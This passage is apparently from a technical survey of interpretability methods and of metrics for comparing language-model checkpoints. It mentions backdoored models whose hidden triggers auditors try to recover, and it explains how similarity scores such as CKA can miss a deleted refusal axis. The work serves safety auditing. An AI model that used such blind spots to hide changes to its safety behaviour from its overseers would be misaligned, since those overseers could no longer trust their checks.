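A *TopK* SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths. In the example, *k* = 2 gives the perfect reconstruction. With *k* = 1, the SAE keeps only "happy" and outputs (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is just 14 per cent of the activation's squared length even though "cat" is missing, so a reconstruction can be good and still leave out a feature.

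Other designs are variations on these two. BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Researchers have since trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and many open-weight models. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes one for Llama-3-8B, with automatically written labels and features that changed the model's output when researchers adjusted them. Scale is no longer much of an obstacle for models of this size. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 directions for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for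 Llama-3-8B, 32 times the number of dimensions in each model's activations. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

### Do the learned features belong to the model?

An SAE always returns some dictionary, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare it with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore first built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them. They then gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity.

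When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs found almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, for example, learned a direction with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK's success suggests that the task was possible.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. If the same holds in language models, an SAE trained on ordinary text is least likely to find rare features, and many of the properties that matter for safety are probably rare.

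For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that could learn less. One had a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which every direction started at random and had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They used four standard scores:

| Score | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
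| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To measure interpretability, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate it. Sparse probing tests how well the single best feature identifies a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Causal editing replaces feature strengths in one input with those from another. After feature strengths are copied from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

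SAEs with a soft-frozen decoder could still adapt a good deal to the model. A decoder direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, 0.6 is almost 30 times the typical chance value. The encoder was also free to learn. The scores of these SAEs therefore show mainly that a large random component in every decoder direction barely affects the test results.

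SAEs with a decoder or encoder fully frozen at random values did worse on most scores. Their explained variance fell to about 0.6, and they scored about 0.57 to 0.63 on causal editing. But in sparse probing, the SAE with the frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one level of sparsity, the same as the fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, one will often match a concept by luck.

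The experiments weaken the common inference that a dictionary with high scores on these tests has recovered the model's own features. They matter much less to someone who wants to use a feature for a particular task. If a feature detects harmful requests in new data, or steering with it has an effect that steering with random features lacks, that is still evidence that the feature is useful, regardless of the rest of the dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

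### Regions with local axes

PCA and SAEs both assume that one set of directions serves the whole activation space. A step along a given direction is supposed to mean the same thing wherever it starts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, drop this assumption with a *mixture of factor analyzers* (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It divides the space into regions, each with its own centre and a few axes of its own:

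*x* = *μ*ₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + noise

Here *μ*ₖ is the centre of region *k*, the columns of *W*ₖ are its local axes, and *z* measures how far the activation lies along each axis. If a region has centre (4, 1) and one axis (0.6, 0.8), the activation (5.2, 2.6) is the centre plus 2 times the axis. In another region, a step along (0.6, 0.8) might mean something else or rarely occur. Rotating the axes within a region doesn't change the fit, so only the plane or subspace they span has meaning.

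Training adjusts the centres, axes and noise levels to make the recorded activations as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new activation belongs to each region. Shafran and colleagues trained such models on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 to 32,000 regions and ten axes per region.

Some regions were narrow. One in Llama covers the word "National", and its axes separate sports leagues from committees and from historic registers. Others cover broad topics such as film genres. In Gemma, using more regions mostly gave narrow ones tied to particular words, while Llama's stayed broad. Related regions tend to be neighbours. Of 670 regions checked, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and several regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise form a larger area. Groups of neighbouring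 regions are a natural way to represent a curved arrangement, like the circle of weekdays, which a single direction cannot capture.

Shafran and colleagues then tested whether the parts of each decomposition correspond to information that the model uses. For the country, continent and language of a place, MFA was 4 to 16 percentage points more accurate than PCA and SAEs in both Gemma and Llama. For the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, MFA scored 80 per cent in Gemma, against 78 for PCA and 65 for an SAE. In Llama, PCA scored 74 per cent, MFA 71 and the SAE 66. The best supervised method reached about 92 per cent in both models. In Gemma, MFA's centres alone were enough for the facts about places, but without the local axes the multiple-choice score fell from 80 to 39 per cent, so the position of the answer was mostly encoded within regions.

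Steering with MFA moves an activation part of the way towards a region's centre. MFA's median score, which combines fluency with how well the text matches the intended concept, was roughly double the SAEs' median in Gemma. In Llama it was about a third higher, except at one of the two layers. However, each method was scored on concepts from its own dictionary, so MFA may have benefited partly from concepts that are easier to express. Prompting the model for the concept worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

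MFA also looked much easier to interpret. Weighted by size, 96 per cent of its decomposition made sense in context, compared with 29 per cent for SAEs. But an MFA decomposition has only two main parts, a centre and an offset, and human annotators judged the offsets by comparing neighbouring examples. For SAEs, a language model checked dozens of existing feature descriptions against the text. Some of the gap may come from the poor quality of those descriptions.

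### The model's own neurons

All these methods fit something new to the activations, but a model's own MLP neurons already come with directions, because each neuron has one fixed output vector. When a neuron fires, it multiplies this vector by its current strength and adds the result to the residual stream. In many recent models the strength can be negative, which reverses the vector's direction.

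Researchers turned away from neurons because each one seemed to mix unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was largely a mistake. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, suggest that about 90 per cent of these poles have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related functions. Another 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

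Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture to neurons gradually gaining new responses during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron looks arbitrary if one examines it only at the end of training. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90 per cent depends on how many weak responses one counts and what one regards as a single function.

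*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, gives firmer tests, using descriptions that AI agents wrote of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That task is fairly easy, since random text is usually about something else. More impressively, the agents could use descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

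Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about a password-cracking tool and to text about the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on varied inputs, but suggests that those inputs often have a common effect.

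*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests neurons as safety tools for open-weight models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using their descriptions, the passages that activate them most and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. This fits the earlier contrast between good detectors and good steering vectors, because a neuron's output vector is by construction a direction the model writes into its activations.

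Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about circuits, the sets of units that together produce a behaviour. They found that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as those made of SAE features, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

### The case for learned dictionaries

Neurons exist only inside MLP blocks. The residual stream also contains the output of attention blocks and has no special axes, so researchers need another set of units to decompose a whole activation or interpret a direction found from labelled data. A learned dictionary provides these units. It can also cover two models, as in the crosscoders that researchers use to compare checkpoints.

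Readable neurons are also less helpful if there are too many of them to read. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in their model's specialised "expert" blocks raised its prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38 to 22 per cent between the smallest and largest model, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained represent a token with 80 to 320 features, few enough for a person to go through, though this covers only one layer and loses part of the activation.

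A concept may also be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. One learned direction could then be a more convenient unit than a group of neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* had earlier found that the principal components of activations in AlexNet, an image model, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than its neurons did. Cammarata would reply that early image networks had architectural faults that later ones have fixed. In InceptionV1, one of those early networks, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but with modern architectural changes 99 to 100 per cent were.

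Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split neurons into cleaner parts by rotating their weights, without running the model. They look for rotations whose effect on the vocabulary is concentrated on a few words, on the grounds that neurons with one coherent meaning have this property.

The neuron results weaken the argument that researchers must train a dictionary before they can study a model. They do not show that dictionaries are useless, and nobody has yet compared neurons and dictionaries on a wide range of safety tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and adding complexity only when they fail. Researchers following that advice would try neurons before SAEs, because neurons need no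 extra training, and would try a probe before either if they had labels.

### Giving a direction a meaning

Whether a direction comes from PCA, an SAE or a neuron, it is initially a list of numbers. The usual way to interpret it is to run the model over a large corpus and collect the passages whose activations have the highest projections onto it. If the passages are all about tax law, the direction is presumably related to that topic. SAE dictionaries contain too many features for people to interpret by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* provides an open pipeline in which language models write explanations of the features and score them.

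Such a reading is easy to check by running the model on new passages, some that fit the explanation and some that don't, and comparing the projections. The main weakness is that the corpus may contain no text that strongly activates the direction, in which case the top passages will be weak or accidental matches. Top passages also show only when a direction is active, not how it affects the output, as the "John" neuron illustrates.

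The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, addresses the output side. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, an informal project written up mostly by an AI model, gives a clear account of the calculation. One nudges the residual stream at layer *ℓ* and records how the final layer moves in response. Averaging over many positions and prompts gives a matrix *J*, and multiplying by the model's output matrix *U* turns the response into a score for every word in the vocabulary:

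word scores for direction *v* = *UJv*

The words with the highest scores are the ones that *v* typically makes more likely. One can test this by steering with *v* and checking whether those words become more likely. The prediction may fail on a particular prompt because *J* is an average and only describes small pushes.

The lens can also be used in reverse, to turn words into a direction. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) did this on Qwen3-1.7B. The resulting vectors worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capital letters but were brittle for complex ones that a few words cannot express. The same limitation probably applies when the lens is used to read a direction, so a list of ten words may not reveal that a direction stands for something like hiding one's intentions.

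A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) produces whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor sees only the description and has to produce the original activation *h*. Both learn to reduce the error

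‖*h* − reconstructor(description)‖²

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that the design is indirect because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. Instead, a description counts as good if it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep them readable by first training both copies on summaries of the preceding text and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance after training on the summaries, and 60 to 80 per cent after full training. The descriptions still contain invented details, so one for a text about a historical dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that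 recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

An NLA description is scored by another trained network, the reconstructor, so rerunning the original model can test only the description's consequences. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the descriptions mentioned a planned rabbit rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then switched to a suitable rhyme in about half of the attempts. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers replaced the word "vodka" in the message with "champagne" and still got a Russian answer. The descriptions eventually led them to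 faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated but their foreign-language replies had not.

*Activation inversion* returns to example texts but has a model write them. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take any direction *v* and write text that activates it. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between *v* and the original model's activations on the text:

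score = maxₜ cos(*v*, *h*ₜ)

Here *h*ₜ is the activation at the *t*-th token of the text. Anyone can repeat this measurement by running the original model once, without trusting the writer or a second trained network.

The writer's first attempt reached an average cosine of 0.80 on activations from text it had not seen, after subtraction of the average activation, compared with 0.60 for the best match in a corpus of 10 million tokens. Inversion is therefore a good way to fill gaps in the corpus. To see whether the texts also help people understand a direction, De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors for 334 known concepts and asked a language model to pick the right concept from ten candidates. They repeated the test with 119 vectors optimised to steer a model towards certain behaviours.

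| Reading shown to the judge | Concepts identified (%) | Behaviours identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted texts | 95.8 | 83.7 |
| NLA descriptions | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| J-lens words | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| Top passages from the corpus | 61.4 | 51.3 |

The difference between inverted texts and NLA descriptions is within the margin of error in both columns. Corpus passages scored low partly because the corpus had only 10 million tokens, whereas researchers can search billions. For SAE features, by contrast, an automatic explainer wrote better descriptions from corpus passages than from inverted texts, perhaps because inverted texts are less varied, although a batch of eight inverted texts activated 89 per cent of the features.

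De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tried to recover hidden triggers. They gave the model small backdoors that each made it produce certain words after a trigger, then passed the direction that detects the trigger to the text writer. 69 per cent of the texts named the trigger when it was a word such as "violin" or "Norway", but none did when it was a three-digit code. Running a text through the model confirms that it activates a direction, but the writer may never produce the text that would matter most to an auditor.

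## How can the activation spaces of two checkpoints be compared?

Further training changes a model's activations, so a direction found beforehand may have moved, weakened or lost its effect. To check, researchers run the checkpoints from before and after this training on the same prompts and record the activation of the same token at the same layer. This gives one table for each checkpoint, *X* and *Y*, with a row per prompt and a column per activation dimension.

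Many scores measure how similar two checkpoints' activations are, and they differ mainly in which changes they ignore. The strictest compare the coordinates directly. Others first allow a rotation of one space, and the most lenient allow any linear transformation. Comparing separately trained models requires a lenient score because their coordinates don't correspond, but a lenient score is also more likely to miss a real change.

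### Cosine and centroid drift

The simplest method is to extract a direction for the same concept from each checkpoint, using the same labelled examples, and take the cosine of the two unit vectors, *u*·*v*. A low cosine does not prove that the model has lost or changed the concept, although it is commonly misread that way. Rotating the whole space and its weights together leaves the outputs unchanged, but if the rotation turns the refusal direction by 90 degrees, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.

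A short fine-tuning run is unlikely to rotate the activation space, since the weights start from the same values and usually change little. Cosines between directions from a model and its fine-tuned version are therefore worth reporting, but they are meaningless between models trained from different random starting weights. Because of noise, two estimates of the same direction from different prompts have a cosine below 1 even within a single checkpoint.

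*Centroid drift* is the change in the mean activation, *ȳ* − *x̄*. It ignores how the activations are spread around their mean. Projecting it onto a direction, such as the refusal direction, shows whether the mean moved towards or away from refusal. But if the activations for harmful and harmless prompts move by the same amount, the model may separate them as well as before. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of fine-tuned guard models, which screen text for other systems, therefore also measures the distance between the two class means, divided by the spread within the classes.

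The same study measures how much of the change falls inside a "safety subspace", the space spanned by several safety-related directions:

share = mean ‖*U*ᵀ(*y* − *x*)‖ / mean ‖*y* − *x*‖

Here *x* and *y* are the activations for one prompt before and after fine-tuning, and the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. A small share can still be larger than a random change would give. For a subspace of *k* out of *d* dimensions, a random change would give about √(*k*/*d*), which is 0.044 for 8 out of 4,096, so a share of 0.1 would be more than twice the random level.

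### Principal angles and stable rank

When a property occupies several directions, the choice of axes within their subspace is arbitrary. *Principal angles* ignore this choice. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), which compares fine-tuned models, gives the usual formula:

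cos *θ*ᵢ = *σ*ᵢ(*Q*_Aᵀ*Q*_B)

The matrices *Q*_A and *Q*_B each have perpendicular unit vectors as columns, which span one of the two subspaces. *σ*ᵢ is the *i*-th singular value of their product, one of the factors by which that product stretches space.

*Skin-Deep* (2026) looks for directions along which activations vary much more in an aligned checkpoint than in its base model. It uses the smallest principal angle to check whether the subspace spanned by these directions contains a known direction, such as the refusal direction, which may be spread over several of them. For instance, the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) has cosines of only 0.6 and 0.8 with the first two axes but lies in the plane they span, so its principal angle with that plane is 0. The smallest angle alone can be misleading when both subspaces have more than one dimension. Any two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional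 space share a line, so their smallest angle is always 0, however much one is tilted relative to the other.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) combines all the angles between two subspaces into one distance, which is 0 when the subspaces are identical and 1 when every angle is 90 degrees. It tracks an eight-dimensional safety subspace, computed from the query projections in the attention blocks of Llama-2-7B-Chat, as the model adapts to one domain after another. The distances were 0.24 to 0.38, compared with 0.996 for random subspaces. The subspace therefore moved, by a typical angle of 22 to 34 degrees, but much less than random drift would imply.

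*Stable rank* ignores where a change points and measures only how many directions it is spread over. If *M* is a matrix of activation changes with singular values *m*₁ ≥ *m*₂ ≥ …, then

stable rank = ‖*M*‖_F² / ‖*M*‖₂² = (*m*₁² + *m*₂² + …) / *m*₁²

where ‖*M*‖_F² is the sum of all squared entries. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 1.02, and three equal values give 3. Rotating or rescaling the space makes no difference. It is tempting to treat a low rank as a sign that safety training has a special, shallow structure. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) tested this with a related measure of rank and ordinary contrasts such as English against French. The shift from alignment training was only 2.7 times as concentrated as these in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 times in Gemma-2-9B.

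### Procrustes distance and CKA

The remaining scores compare whole tables, usually after centring them (subtracting each column's mean). *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) divides methods into those that fit a map from one space to the other and those that compare the relations within each space.

*Procrustes distance* fits a map, but only a rotation or reflection *R*. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, define it as the squared error that remains after the best rotation:

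min ‖*XR* − *Y*‖_F² = ‖*X*‖_F² + ‖*Y*‖_F² − 2(*s*₁ + *s*₂ + …)

The *s*ᵢ are the singular values of *X*ᵀ*Y*. Researchers usually first divide each table by its Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, so that the distance ignores overall scale and lies between 0 and 2. A distance of 0 means that the activations match after a rotation, so an old steering vector may need the same rotation to work in the new checkpoint.

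*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares relations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for neural networks. In its linear form, one computes the dot product between the activations of every pair of prompts, once for each checkpoint. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables of dot products, and it simplifies to

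CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖_F² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖_F ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖_F)

CKA is 1 if the tables of dot products match up to scale. Rotations preserve dot products, so CKA is unaffected by them as well as by overall scale. The two checkpoints can have different numbers of dimensions. The numerator equals *s*₁² + *s*₂² + …, so the squaring gives the largest shared axes even more weight than they have in Procrustes distance.

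CKA can also be high because there are few prompts. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it approaches 1 even for random numbers when dimensions greatly outnumber examples. The activations for different prompts are then nearly perpendicular, so any two tables of their dot products look alike. For independent random activations, the expected value is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*) for *d* dimensions and *n* prompts. With 2,048 dimensions, it is 0.97 for 64 prompts, the number used in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, and still 0.5 for 2,048 prompts. Real activations vary mostly along fewer axes, so the inflation is smaller. A debiased version of CKA corrects for this inflation by leaving out each prompt's similarity to itself.

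### SVCCA and fitted linear maps

*Singular vector canonical correlation analysis* (SVCCA) ignores stretching as well as rotation. It reduces each table to the principal components that explain, say, 99 per cent of its variance. It then finds one direction in each reduced space such that the two projections correlate as strongly as possible, and repeats this for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is the average correlation:

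SVCCA = (*ρ*₁ + *ρ*₂ + … + *ρ*ₖ) / *k*

The SVCCA score stays the same under any invertible linear transformation, provided that the retained components span the same space. Kornblith and colleagues object to this invariance because the sizes of axes carry information, as networks trained from different starting weights end up with similar large components. They also prove that a score fully invariant to such transformations can't distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as examples. With 2,048 dimensions and 500 prompts, plain canonical correlation would normally score any two models as identical. SVCCA avoids this by discarding small components, but the component of interest may be among them.

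A *ridge map* predicts one checkpoint's activations from the other's:

*B* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + *λI*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*Y*,  *R*² = 1 − ‖*Y* − *XB*‖_F² / ‖*Y*‖_F²

The constant *λ* keeps the map from overfitting, as it did for the whitened direction. When *λ* is close to 0, an invertible linear transformation of *X* leaves the score unchanged, but one of *Y* can change it, so the result depends on which checkpoint is used to predict the other. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) fits linear maps in both directions for this reason. *R*² also needs to be computed on prompts that were not used to fit the map.

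A map between two models' activations may predict well without transferring behaviour. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained small networks to translate activations between models. For three pairs of models, 45 to 50 per cent of translated activations were closest to the correct one among 20 candidates, compared with 5 per cent by chance. Inserting the translated activations into the second model had a detectable effect on its text for only one of the three pairs.

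### What a global score can miss

Suppose a model's activations have a content axis with variance 100 and a refusal axis with variance 1, and fine-tuning deletes the refusal axis completely. Then CKA is

100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.99995

The other scores barely react either:

| Score | Space rotated by 90 degrees | Refusal axis deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of old and new refusal direction | 0 | undefined |
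| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.99995 |
| Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0 | 0.0099 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 1 | 1 |
| *R*², new activations predicted from old | 1 | 1 |
| *R*², old activations predicted from new | 1 | 0.990 |
| *R*², old refusal axis predicted from new | 1 | 0 |

The content axis alone explains 99 per cent of the variance, so SVCCA discards the refusal axis before the comparison and does not detect the loss. Only the last row, which scores the refusal axis separately, shows the loss clearly.

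Ding and colleagues found that CKA has the same weakness when applied to BERT, an older language model. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest, until each measure showed a larger difference than it does between two copies of BERT trained from different starting weights. CKA passed this threshold only after 97 per cent of the components were gone, when the accuracy of a probe for the sentiment of film reviews had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (guessing gives 50). Procrustes distance passed it at about 85 per cent, when the probe's accuracy was 70 per cent. A weighted form of canonical correlation passed it at about 55 per cent, but it was too sensitive to the starting weights. By this measure, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other copy than from any other layer in its own network. Procrustes distance was the best compromise in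 their tests.

CKA can also be very sensitive to changes that hardly matter. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which moving a single example in one of two identical sets of activations lowered CKA almost to 0 without affecting how well the classes could be separated. The survey also found that no measure consistently did best across the tests it reviewed.

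Fine-tuning could also change whether the model refuses by adding the same vector to every activation, as steering does. Centring would subtract that vector, so CKA would be 1. Procrustes distance, SVCCA and a ridge map would miss the change too. A global score can therefore be close to 1 despite a change that matters a great deal for safety, whether a small axis disappears or all activations shift together. To rule this out, researchers have to measure the relevant directions and the centroid drift directly.

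### When high CKA implies the other scores

In *Contravariance Theory*, a mathematical study of how to compare neural networks with each other and with brains, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that linear CKA close to 1 guarantees a good match after rotation and rescaling. A ridge map can imitate any rotation and rescaling, so it must then predict well too. In general the unexplained share of variance, 1 − *R*², is at most a constant times √(1 − CKA). If the number of axes in use stays fixed and none becomes vanishingly small, the bound improves to a constant times 1 − CKA. The guarantee concerns total variance, so a small refusal axis can be lost even when CKA is close to 1. In the deletion example CKA is 0.99995 and *R*² is 0.990 or higher, as the theorem would suggest.

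The converse fails. Yamins and Nayebi construct two layers that compute the same function from two features. One layer has *M* copies of the first feature and one copy of the second, and the other layer has the reverse. Each layer predicts the other perfectly with a linear map, so *R*² is 1. But the copies inflate different axes, and

CKA = 2*M* / (*M*² + 1)

For *M* = 10 this is about 0.20, and it tends to 0 as *M* grows. The two layers encode the same information, and their CKA is low because they emphasize its parts differently. A low CKA on its own is therefore weak evidence that two models compute different things. The example also contradicts a common description of CKA, found for instance in *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), as a measure of whether two checkpoints encode the same subspace.

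### The ratio of harmful to harmless change

Fine-tuning changes activations on all kinds of prompts, mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, try to isolate the safety-specific part by computing CKA separately on harmful and harmless prompts:

*r* = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

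If CKA at some layer is 0.90 on harmful prompts and 0.95 on harmless ones, then *r* = 2, and by this measure the layer changed twice as much on the harmful ones.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on worked solutions in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The data contained nothing harmful, yet the share of harmful requests the models fulfilled rose from 10 to 20 per cent in the smaller model and from 13 to 25 per cent in the larger. With 300 prompts of each kind, *r* was high from layer 20 to 26 of the smaller model, peaking at 2.27 at layer 23. In the larger model, *r* was 1.25 to 1.50 at layers 15 to 19 and fell below 1 at layers 21 to 27. They used these layer ranges to choose where to apply a penalty during training.

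The ratio is unreliable where both changes are tiny. CKA values of 0.9998 and 0.9999 also give *r* = 2, which is why the paper disregards the early layers. The ratio also depends on the choice of prompts, since harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and wording as well as in harm. Computing the same ratio for two harmless topics would show how far it differs from 1 for reasons unrelated to safety.

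The ratio *r* also doesn't measure which way the activations moved. Zhu and colleagues measured this by projecting the change in activations on harmful prompts onto a direction that separates refusal from compliance. In the larger model, the projection was negative at every layer in the band, with a mean of −7.08, so the activations moved away from refusal. In the smaller model, it changed sign from layer to layer and averaged −0.013. The smaller model therefore showed almost no net movement along this direction, although it had the higher ratio and its harmful answers had doubled.

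### Similar activations, different answers

High similarity across a whole layer is also weak evidence that two models solve problems in the same way. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning to 14 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and computed CKA for all 91 pairs of models. The average was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Pairs that gave different answers had more similar activations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Two models with about 70 billion parameters followed the same pattern. Mathematics was the exception (0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones), perhaps because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic.

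The agreement was concentrated in the earlier layers. Usama and Chang divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 they report elsewhere for deep layers, so it may depend heavily on where they divided the models.

A probe for correctness trained on one model was right 66 per cent of the time when applied to another, only slightly more often than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9 per cent). Ablating the directions that the probe relied on changed 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test. The models therefore share a little information about correctness but seem to make little use of it. These experiments compare answers and activations, not the steps of reasoning, so the claim that models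 "disagree on reasoning" is partly an inference.

The absolute CKA values also need caution. The trained models scored 0.612 on all 800 problems, well below their scores on either the hard or the easy subset. The subsets had only 201 and 224 problems, few enough to inflate CKA in models with thousands of dimensions. Because the subsets were similar in size, this inflation doesn't explain the gap between their scores. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, so some of the similarity between language models evidently comes from their architecture and from the measure itself.

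### Comparing model families through anchors

CKA compares whole spaces, but a similar idea works for single directions. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, describe a direction by its cosines with the activations of a fixed set of prompts, the *anchors*. If *z*ᵢ is a model's activation on anchor *i* and *z̄* is the mean over all anchors, then

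coordinate *i* of direction *v* = cos(*v*, *z*ᵢ − *z̄*)

Suppose three anchors have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), whose mean is zero. The direction (1, 0) then has anchor coordinates (1, 0, −0.71). If the whole space rotates by 90 degrees, the direction becomes (0, 1), but its anchor coordinates stay the same. With 300 anchors, a direction from any model becomes a list of 300 numbers, however many dimensions the model's activations have.

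Kim and Han computed mean differences for ten behavioural axes, including refusal, toxicity, sycophancy and sentiment, in chat models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same axis had a mean cosine of +0.79 in anchor coordinates. Gemma's mean cosine with this group was only +0.19, and on some axes its direction pointed partly the opposite way. A smaller Gemma model also differed from the group. The +0.79 is somewhat optimistic because Kim and Han picked the layer for each model that maximised this agreement. However, they report that the agreement was stable over a broad range of middle layers.

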